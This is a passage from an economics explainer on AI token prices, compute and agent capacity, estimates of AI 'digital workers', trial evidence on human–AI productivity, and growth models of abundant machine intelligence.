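More worryingly, six of the benchmarks showed signs that test questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu dropped these six, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998). But under two of the three statistical treatments, the part of the price fall that came from rising capability shrank by about half. Benchmarks can show which model is better without accurately measuring by how much, and a price index needs both.

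For buyers who will switch to any model that passes a given test, the price has probably fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. The average listed price has fallen much more slowly. Neither price covers the whole cost of finished work, which also includes failed attempts and the people who check the results. Suppose a law firm pays $1 for a model to review a contract and $20 for a lawyer to check the review. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the total falls from $21 to about $20.08.

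### Why spending rises while the price falls

Total spending is price times quantity, so it rises if use grows faster than the price falls. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports growth of about 10-fold a year in two proxies for use, Google's token count and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View.

Buyers have also moved to more demanding models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If spending per question had stayed constant, measured progress on GPQA Diamond would have been about half as fast.

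Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These figures include training as well as inference.

### What buyers will pay for a better model

If last year's performance now costs a small fraction of what it did, customers who still pay for the newest model must value the improvement. Large customers negotiate discounts in private, which makes it hard to observe how much they value it, but list prices offer some clues. The average price of the models in Zhu's index rose by about 7 per cent a year while their capability climbed, so sellers were able to offer better models instead of lower prices.

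Price gaps between models on sale at the same time are another clue to how much buyers value intelligence. According to Epoch AI, $300 in May 2026 bought about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index. Some customers evidently thought a token from Claude was worth at least five times as much. They may have been paying partly for speed, reliability or data protection, so the price gap is an upper estimate of the premium they paid for intelligence itself.

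The $300 comes from reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to that much on tokens each day. If an engineer's time costs $50 to $100 an hour, as Epoch AI assumed in another calculation, the allowance equals 38 to 75 per cent of a day's pay. Engineers may spend less than the full allowance, and Apple is only one rich company. Still, the allowance suggests that at least one employer thinks machine intelligence may be worth a large fraction of a skilled wage, even when a person is still doing the job.

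### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the stock will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

Better chips account for less than half of this growth in sales. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. The rest of the growth comes from customers spending more.

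Growth in computing power understates the growth in chips' capacity to run AI agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit calculations (a low-precision arithmetic common in AI) had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses an index that rates chips on memory, the links between chips, and calculations per second.

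Memory matters because the chips must fetch data from it for every token a model writes. The model first reads the whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips fetch the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the data saved from reading the request. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch did the calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes, and the saved data for an 8,000-token request adds about a quarter of a gigabyte per user. Fetching the weights once serves every user on the rack, so serving more people at the same time is more efficient, up to about 870 users for requests of this length. Beyond that, the chips are calculating as fast as they can, and adding users slows everyone down. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the limit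 is about 130 users.

For this reason, the number of tokens the world can produce depends heavily on the length of the requests. Epoch AI calculated that all of Nvidia's latest-generation chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second when answering requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million when answering requests of 128,000. Agents tend to need the longer requests.

None of these growth rates includes better algorithms. If capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold a year and the calculations needed for each task also fall by two-thirds a year, machines could do about 14 times as much work of a fixed quality each year. If capacity grows 2.6-fold, they could do about eight times as much. These rough estimates describe potential more than actual use, because most customers put part of the gain towards more capable models. Even so, both are far faster than the 0.5 to 2 per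 cent a year at which the human supply plausibly grows.

### From tokens to workers

To compare how much human and machine intelligence there is, we have to convert machine output into human work. Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI in October 2025 does this in two stages. The first stage estimates how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia chip) for running models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they ran at between 5 and 30 per cent of their top speed, which gives about 10^25 calculations a day. Each GPT-5 token takes between 100 and 600 billion calculations, so that is enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

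As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT sent perhaps 4 billion messages a day, at around 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for other companies' software that uses the model gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

The second stage is to decide how many tokens equal one person's working day, and here the methods diverge:

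| Basis for the conversion | One human worker equals | OpenAI's digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for an hour of human work | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million |
| Calculations in a human brain | 10^15 a second | about 100,000 |

The first row assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute for eight hours, and that a token of human thought is equivalent to a token of GPT-5's output. The second row uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so eight hours of work would take between 800,000 and 8 million tokens.

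Epoch AI combined the first two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It mentions the third only for comparison. The second method seems the most trustworthy of the three because it starts from finished work, although that work is software, which is one of the things language models do best. On those tasks, GPT-5 cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a programmer's time.

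Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the other chips were suitable for running similar models, the world's potential digital workforce was several times larger than OpenAI's.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier agents at the same time, where an agent is one continuously running session of a top model (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). The supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye used the projected shipments to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied it by the number of sessions each chip can run.

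An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so the agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The number of sessions per chip depends above all on the model. If the same hardware ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, it could support about 1.9 billion agents, 11 times the top of the range for frontier models. A chip can run fewer agents if each one has to respond faster, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and hardware, counts DeepSeek V4 Pro agents separately at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second.

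The estimate also assumes that every chip runs agents, but companies use many chips for training and experiments, and a shortage of data centres could leave others idle. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, the agents would still work as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees and bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either revenue will grow faster than that, prices will fall, or a lot of capacity will go unsold.

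Comparing the 2026 range with the 2025 figure of 7 million would not give a valid growth rate. The 2025 figure covers one company's existing chips and adjusts for how much work a token does. The 2026 range covers future chips worldwide and counts an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's, although agents work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

### How far to trust the counts

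A digital worker equals a human worker only on tasks that AI can do, and most jobs include some that it can't. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An extra million digital workers may therefore add much less than an extra million people would. But AI can also do some things that no person can, and a count of human-equivalent hours leaves these out.

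Idle capacity is a second problem, because an agent that could work all night adds nothing if nobody has given it a task. The evidence is mixed. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the latest Nvidia chips could supply between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, while demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges allow for spare capacity, but demand was growing about 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, demand would overtake even a hundredfold surplus, the most these estimates allow, in a little over four years. By October, Li and Bye were asking whether there would be enough work for all the agents.

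Many tokens also do no useful work, as with the agents that mostly reread old text. The calculation for OpenAI avoids some of this by counting what the model writes. But the figure used to check the result is the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported in July 2025, which probably includes text that its models only read. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for short requests, only a ninth of such a total is output. Some output may also have no economic value, such as a draft that somebody deletes or a program that fails.

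Meta's token use provides a rough test of the conversion rates. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts into about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If we convert tokens to labor at the speed of human thought, each employee had the help of about four digital workers, or more than 350,000 across the company. At the rates from METR's tasks, each had the help of about 0.125 to 1.25 digital workers. The first estimate is hard to believe, because Meta still needs 85,000 people. The second is plausible, but the top of its range is ten times the bottom.

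## How can the contributions of people and machines be told apart?

Meta's token counts measure how much its employees use AI, but not how much less they would get done without it. Economists have four main ways to estimate the difference: run trials with and without AI, run trials that vary the AI's capability or the person's skill, infer contributions from what firms pay, or fit a production function to data on a whole economy. The estimates can differ widely even when every one is right, because "contribution" has more than one meaning.

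### Dividing the credit

Suppose a person working alone scores 60 on a test, an AI working alone scores 50, and the two together score 90. Adding the AI raises the person's score by 30 points, and adding the person raises the AI's score by 40. These gains add up to 70, which leaves 20 of the 90 points unassigned.

If the test has 100 questions and the pair gets a question right whenever either partner could, the 20 points are the questions that both partners can answer. Only the person can answer another 40, and only the AI can answer another 30. If either partner were removed, the other would still answer the 20 shared questions, so neither partner's added points include them.

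The Shapley value divides the whole score between the partners. Each partner's share is the number of points it adds when it joins, averaged over the two possible orders. The AI adds 50 points if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so it gets 40. The person adds 60 or 40, and gets 50. In the 100-question test, this is the same as giving each partner the questions that only it can answer and half of the questions both can answer. The method treats the partners alike, but splitting the shared questions equally is a convention that no experiment could show to be correct.

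The Shapley value also doesn't predict what would happen if we added more of either partner. A second copy of the same AI would answer the same 50 questions and add nothing, even though the first copy gets credit for 40 points. Suppose instead that a better AI can also answer 20 of the questions that only the person could answer before. It scores 70 alone, and its Shapley value rises from 40 to 50, but the pair still scores 90. If the improvement had covered the ten questions that neither partner could answer, the pair would have scored 100. To predict the effect of adding intelligence, we need its marginal product, which depends on what the new intelligence can do that the existing partners can't.

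The division also depends on how the AI takes the test alone. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, gave multiple-choice questions to people, to AI models, and to people who could chat with a model. In high-school mathematics, people scored 41 per cent alone and 70 per cent when they could go straight to OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 49 per cent when it had to reply with a single letter, and 85 per cent when it could write out a full answer. The Shapley values for the two cases are very different:

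| How GPT-4o answered alone | AI alone | Person alone | Together | AI's Shapley value | Person's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 49 | 41 | 70 | 39 | 31 |
| Full answer | 85 | 41 | 70 | 57 | 13 |

The person's credit falls by more than half, though the person and the pair have not changed. In the second case, the person lowers the AI's score by 15 points, partly because Chang and colleagues prevented participants from copying and pasting the question, so the model often worked from an incomplete version.

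### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who may use AI and compare the two groups' results. The difference estimates what the AI adds to the person, which is the 30 points in the example above. This method needs no theory about prices or markets, but people must accept the condition they are given. To show what the person adds to the AI, the trial must also have the AI do the task alone.

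METR (2026) has run two trials with experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. They took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although Fortune reported that they had expected it to speed them up.

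METR's second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Another 47 developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long each task took.

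A reanalysis supports the idea that the trial missed some of the biggest gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. If the tasks developers held back from the trial were like these, the true average is higher. The problem will probably get worse, because the more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to recruit people who will work without it.

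Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem but creates others. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if some of the time saved was on low-value work. METR's own staff, who knew how inaccurate the developers' expectations had been in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

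Even people who accept their assigned condition may not use the AI they are given. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in early 2024. Alibaba gave about half of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. On an average day, a worker with the assistant used its suggestions in only 29 per cent of chats.

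Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9 per cent and the whole chat by 1.1 per cent. To estimate the effect of using the assistant, Ni and colleagues essentially divided these figures by the increase in use that access caused, which gave 27.6 per cent and 4.1 per cent. This assumes that access made no difference to workers who ignored the suggestions, and the researchers found no effect on workers who never used them. The smaller figures measure Alibaba's gain in those four weeks. The larger ones would predict the gain from universal use only if reluctant workers would have benefited as much as willing ones.

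That seems unlikely. Workers with high customer ratings used the assistant less, and for the top fifth, using it lowered their ratings and led more customers to come back with the same problem. The assistant's measured contribution also depends on which outcome is chosen. Across all workers, ratings rose slightly, but customers came back within three days just as often, so the chats got faster and more pleasant without solving more problems.

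### Varying the AI or the person

A trial that only compares people working with and without one AI shows what that AI adds, but not what a better one would add. To measure the marginal return to machine intelligence, researchers have to test AIs of different capability.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work either without AI or with one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of compute. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators worked 12.3 per cent faster and earned 16.1 per cent more per minute. The elasticity of earnings per minute with respect to training compute was therefore about 0.065. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

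The same design gave a less certain result for other professions. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and again used 13 models. Task time fell by 8 per cent for each year of progress in the models. Ten times as much training compute cut task time by about 6 per cent, but a difference that large would appear about three times in ten even if compute had no effect. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but this split depends on the imprecise estimate of compute's effect.

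To measure quality, Merali had expert graders mark analysis and writing tasks out of seven, comparing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. People alone averaged 3.52. AI alone gained about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. But people with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, so they improved the work of the weakest models and made the work of the strongest ones worse.

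In this setting, a better model made people faster but did not improve the finished work. Participants may not have recognised a better answer, or may have stopped once the work seemed good enough, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. A firm that used the strongest model's answer unchanged would have got a much higher return on the same improvement in the model. The marginal return to machine intelligence therefore depends partly on who makes the final decision.

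Comparing models is also less controlled than comparing doses of a drug, because newer models differ from older ones in style, speed and training data as well as capability. Training compute is only a rough measure of intelligence. Participants could use only a text chat, so the trial provides little evidence about AI agents that operate software themselves.

Other researchers have varied the person instead. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution in an email to their boss. They randomized access to an AI assistant, but not participants' education. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations for people with less education and by 0.834 for people with more. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations.

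AI added about 0.41 less to the better-educated group, which is the same as saying that education was worth about 0.41 less to people who had AI. On this task, AI and schooling were substitutes. But because Cruces and colleagues could not assign education at random, the gap may also reflect income, confidence or anything else that goes with schooling. The assistant also did not replace all of the difference. When both groups answered further questions without AI, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations remained between them among those who had used it.

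### Can a pair do more than either partner could?

The 100-question example assumes that the pair can answer only the questions that either partner could answer alone. Real pairs may do better, for instance if the AI's partly correct answer gives the person an idea. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure this gain, which they call synergy. They used the ChatBench data, which covers 667 people and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

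Their model gives each person one level of ability when working alone and another when working with AI:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. Because many people answer each question, the model can separate able people from people who happened to get easy questions. On average, working with Llama raised the chance of a correct answer by 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24.

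The two abilities were related but distinct. Their correlation was 0.34 in the full sample and 0.64 among people who had answered twice as many questions alone, which makes the second figure more trustworthy. Working with AI also roughly halved the advantage of people who were good at answering the questions alone. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports something similar from a trial in which people taught themselves a technical subject. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained from AI, but skill at questioning it and checking its answers did. A single measure of human intelligence may therefore be a poor guide to what a person contributes when working with AI.

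Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest a real but modest synergy between people and AI. When they judged the AI by its full answers, the pair beat the better partner by 4.6 percentage points (interval 0.9 to 8.1) on questions that both would probably get wrong alone. Their finding that people improved with AI even on questions the AI could not solve alone is weaker evidence, because that test judged the AI by its one-letter answers. GPT-4o does far better when it can write out its reasoning, so it could probably have solved some of those questions in conversation.

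They found no such gain when people saw an AI's advice but could not discuss it. In an earlier experiment with questions from an American law-school entrance test, people alone got 58.2 per cent right, the AI 65 per cent, and people who saw its advice 69.3 per cent. The advice raised people's scores by 24.7 points on the questions the AI got right and lowered them by 14.2 points on those it got wrong. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right only 37 per cent of the time, the average gain would have been about zero. So a trial of one AI can poorly predict how much another would help, even for the same people doing the same task.

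The gap between the two models was also smaller when they worked with people. When the models worked alone and gave one-letter answers, GPT-4o scored 32 points higher than Llama, but its lead was only about six points when each worked with a person. When the models gave full answers alone, Chang and colleagues found a gap of 25 points, which shrank to between five and nine with a person. Like Merali's results on quality, this means that gains in a model's score when it works alone can greatly overstate what the improvement is worth to its users. However, multiple-choice scores have a ceiling, so people who already get most questions right have little room to improve with a better model.

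### What firms pay

Trials cover a few tasks for a few weeks. Firms' spending, by contrast, covers the whole economy, and under competition it reveals how much each input adds. Suppose a firm sells Y units of output at price P and buys M units of machine intelligence at price r. It will keep buying until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

P × marginal product of M = r

Multiplying both sides by M and dividing by the firm's sales, PY, gives:

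marginal product of M × M/Y = rM/(PY)

The left side is the elasticity of output with respect to machine intelligence, and the right side is the fraction of sales that the firm spends on it. With competition and constant returns to scale, sales just cover costs, so this is also the cost share. If AI makes up 3 per cent of a law firm's costs, 1 per cent more AI should yield 0.03 per cent more legal work. If it yielded more, the firm would already have bought more AI.

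That last step fails when prices fall quickly, because firms need time to adjust. Suppose the price of AI falls tenfold overnight. Until the law firm changes how it works, it gets as much from AI as before, but AI's share of its costs drops from 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Using more AI would be well worth the money, and the cost share now understates how much that would add. When the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 13-fold a year, as it has for buyers who always switch to the cheapest model, many firms may never fully adjust.

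Falling prices also make it harder to work out what AI costs firms that own their chips, because the yearly cost of a chip includes the value it loses. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the price of AI hardware of constant quality fell about 27 per cent a year from 2013 to 2024, and they assume that 15.6 per cent of the stock wears out each year. At those rates, chips bought for $100 are worth about $62 a year later. Adding 5 per cent interest to the $38 loss brings the owner's cost for the year to about $43. Ignoring the fall in price would put the cost at $21 and roughly halve AI's cost share.

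Market power distorts the shares. If a firm sells at 25 per cent above cost and AI makes up 3 per cent of its costs, AI spending is only 2.4 per cent of its sales, so the share of sales understates the elasticity. An employer with few local rivals can pay workers less than their marginal product, which makes labour's share too small and the machines' share too large. AI companies' power over their own prices distorts the shares less as long as customers pay for each use, because customers still buy only what is worth the price to them. Under a flat monthly subscription, however, an extra query is free, so customers may keep making queries until the last one is worth almost nothing, even though the share still includes a substantial payment for AI.

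Even under perfect competition, an input's cost share shows only how small changes in that input affect output. Water is a tiny part of a bakery's costs, but the bakery can't make bread without it. Likewise, we can't use AI's cost share to predict what would happen if firms lost AI altogether or had a hundred times as much.

### Fitting a production function

To predict larger changes, economists need the shape of the production function, including how easily machines and people can replace each other. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated one for the United States. They combine inputs in stages, first skilled labour (people with a college degree) with equipment, then that bundle with AI capital, then the result with less-skilled labour and buildings. The stage with AI is:

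B = [μ·X^λ + (1−μ)·M^λ]^(1/λ)

Here X is the bundle of skilled labour and equipment, M is AI capital, and μ is the weight on the bundle. The elasticity of substitution between X and M is 1/(1−λ).

Luduvice and Pinheiro looked for the values that best reproduce the country's wages, labour's share of income and the returns on different kinds of capital. They estimated λ at −0.118, which makes the elasticity of substitution 0.89, and the weight on AI at 2.4 per cent. AI and the bundle are therefore weak complements, so AI's share of spending falls a little when AI gets cheaper. The elasticity remained below one in the researchers' statistical checks.

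The larger doubts are about what they measured. Their own series for AI chips was too short to use, so they substituted investment in all computers and related equipment. Much of that equipment has nothing to do with AI, and the category excludes software, including the models themselves. The estimate may therefore reflect how well office computers and ordinary servers complement skilled workers more than how well language models do.

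The method also depends on the cost-share rule, because Luduvice and Pinheiro assume that firms pay each input its marginal product. In their model, halving the price of AI eventually raises the stock of AI capital by 89 per cent and output by 1.0 per cent. AI capital initially earns 1.3 per cent of output, so the cost-share rule alone would predict a gain of about 0.8 per cent. If slow adjustment has made AI's share too small, the estimated weight is probably also too small.

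The weight itself also does not measure how much AI contributes. When Luduvice and Pinheiro double the weight without changing prices, output falls by 1.9 per cent, because the economy then relies more on an input it has little of.

Some analysts apply an assumed production function to a single firm. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used several economic models to estimate the effect on total output. All of them implied that AI coding agents had more than doubled total output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and notes that colleagues disagree with the result.

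Luduvice and Pinheiro's national estimate finds that AI complements skilled labour, whereas the trial by Cruces and colleagues found that it substitutes for education. Both findings can hold because skilled people do many tasks, and AI can replace their skill in one while making their skill in others more valuable. If AI drafts a consultant's reports, for example, the consultant's writing matters less and the ability to win over clients may matter more. A trial that fixes the task can detect only the replacement, while an estimate for the whole economy includes both effects. A recent trial is therefore the better guide to what AI adds to a known task. Economists need something like the national estimate to predict wages or total output, but with data on AI itself.

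## What happens to output when intelligence becomes abundant?

Even without good data on AI, economists can work out what different assumptions imply. The neuroscientist Kording and the labour economist Marinescu do this with a two-sector model of an economy in which machine intelligence grows very fast and everything else grows slowly or not at all.

The intelligence sector does whatever people could do remotely, such as writing software or preparing accounts. The physical sector does whatever needs a body or a machine in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought, but they count as physical because somebody has to be there. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, which is AI in the intelligence sector and buildings and equipment in the physical sector. Workers can move freely between the two.

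### A ceiling on output

The outputs of the two sectors combine like this:

Y = [(1−α)·P^ρ + α·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here P is physical output, I is intelligence output, and α, which is between zero and one, is the weight on intelligence. The elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 1/(1−ρ), so they are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if ρ is between zero and one. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula because the elasticity stays the same however much of each input there is.

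If α is ½, ρ is −1 (an elasticity of 0.5) and P is fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1 + 1/I). When I is 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even infinite intelligence would only double the original output. Similarly, a delivery company with ten vans can deliver more parcels by planning better, but once every van is taking the best possible route, it needs more vans to increase deliveries further.

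If ρ is ½ instead, the elasticity is 2 and the formula becomes Y = (½ + ½√I)². Output now has no ceiling:

| Intelligence | Output, complements (ρ = −1) | Intelligence's share of income | Output, substitutes (ρ = ½) | Intelligence's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 0% | Infinite | 100% |

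The ceiling exists only because physical output, P, is fixed. When ρ is negative, the ceiling is P·(1−α)^(1/ρ), so doubling P doubles the ceiling. In that case, an economy with unlimited intelligence would grow at the same rate as its physical sector.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured the elasticity between the two sectors. Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.6, the middle of a range that other economists estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The analogy is loose, since factory workers supply physical effort as well as intelligence. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, cites the same estimates but points out that they concern traditional capital. It tries elasticities from 0.8 to 1.6 for AI and labour, which allows them to be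 either complements or substitutes.

The weights are even less certain. Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of 0.2, which they chose to illustrate a particular path for wages. That weight largely determines the ceiling on output. If both sectors start at 1, as in the example above, unlimited intelligence would raise output about 11-fold at their values. With a weight of 0.3, which is closer to the share of American earnings that goes to manual occupations, the gain would be about sixfold.

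An 11-fold gain would allow 25 years of growth at 10 per cent a year. So even if Kording and Marinescu are right that returns to intelligence level off, by their own numbers the economy could still change enormously first.

Kording and Marinescu also offer indirect evidence for a ceiling. Computers and communications technology improved very rapidly, yet added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. This fits the theory, but slow adoption by firms could also explain it. They also cite the Swedish finding that cognitive ability levels off among top earners, but the larger Finnish and Norwegian samples show no plateau.

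Wages in the model depend on two opposing forces. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical jobs. Abundant intelligence makes those jobs more productive, which raises wages, but more workers share the same physical capital, which lowers them. If the amount of AI stays fixed while it takes over more tasks, wages rise and then fall. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. With the baseline values, automation can lower wages only if the intelligence sector's share of employment falls, so that share is useful to track.

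In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording and Marinescu argue that the outcome depends on how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. They think this explains much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. Economists' forecasts of mild effects make sense if the sectors are complements, and AI researchers' forecasts of upheaval do if the sectors are substitutes.

### Who earns the income

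When an input becomes abundant, its price falls. If the abundant input complements the scarce one, its price falls by more than its quantity rises, so its owners earn less in total. In the example with ρ = −1, the owners of intelligence earn 0.5 when I is 1. When I is 10, they earn 9 per cent of an output of 1.82, or about 0.17.

Matthew Barnett notes in an article for Epoch AI that agriculture made up most of the output of many pre-industrial societies but is only 1 to 2 per cent of American GDP today. By contrast, the textile industry's share of the British economy grew during the Industrial Revolution, when powered looms and spinning machines made cloth much cheaper to produce.

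Machines can replace people throughout the intelligence sector and still earn a smaller share of the economy's income. Suppose the sector starts with half of all income and machines earn a fifth of that, or 10 per cent of the total. Intelligence then becomes ten times as abundant, and machines replace people until they earn 90 per cent of the sector's income. But the sector now earns only 9 per cent of all income, so the machines' share of the total falls to 8 per cent.

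Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe this as a race. They use a task model in which the tasks are complements, and find that

machine income / human income = (b/(1−b))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

where b is the automation share, K is the stock of machines and L is labour. Automating more tasks raises the first term. Building more machines to do the same tasks lowers the second, because ρ is negative.

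For example, let ρ be −1. If machines do half of all tasks and K is ten times L, the ratio is 0.1 and machines earn 9 per cent of income. If the automation share rises to three-quarters, their share of income rises to 47 per cent. If K then rises to a hundred times L with no further automation, their share falls to 8 per cent. Aghion and colleagues show that the two forces can balance, keeping the machines' share steady and well below 100 per cent even when almost every task is automated.

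In Kording and Marinescu's model, income shifts from intelligence to physical workers and the owners of physical capital. If chips count as physical capital, as they do for Growiec and colleagues, those owners include the owners of data centres.

### Machines that replace workers everywhere

A much older model by the economist Robin Hanson has no ceiling. In the simplest version, which Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wrote long before today's language models, output is

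Y = A·L^a·K^b·C^c

where C is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and L is labour. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, including in physical jobs. Ordinary computers complement workers, and intelligent machines substitute for them.

At first, intelligent machines cost more than workers, so nobody builds any. Cheaper computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually a machine worker becomes as cheap as a human one. Investors then build as many as are profitable, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

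Growth in this model is

growth = (g + a·n + c·d) / (1 − b − c)

where g is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and c at 0.02, with technology growing 1 per cent a year, population growing 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halving every two years. That gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year. Once machines can replace workers, labour's weight of 0.25 moves from a to c. The economy then depends much more on something that is getting cheaper by about 30 per cent a year, and growth jumps to 45 per cent, which doubles output every 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human, so that people keep a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

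Output in Hanson's model avoids the ceiling for two reasons. The formula sets the elasticity at exactly one, so no input can cap output, and K grows because people reinvest part of what the economy produces. Kording and Marinescu hold physical capital fixed in most of their simulations, which is reasonable for a few years but less so for a few decades.

Restrepo reaches a similar result without fixing the elasticity. He assumes that, with enough compute, machines will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work. For physical work, computers control robots and other equipment, and "compute" means computing power and energy combined.

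Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks and supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it. Producing energy is a likely example. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, can stay the same size while everything else expands.

In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck tasks. If they did only some, the output of those tasks would keep growing while the output of the others stayed fixed. An extra unit of output from the other tasks would become so valuable that it would be worth moving compute to them, however much compute they needed.

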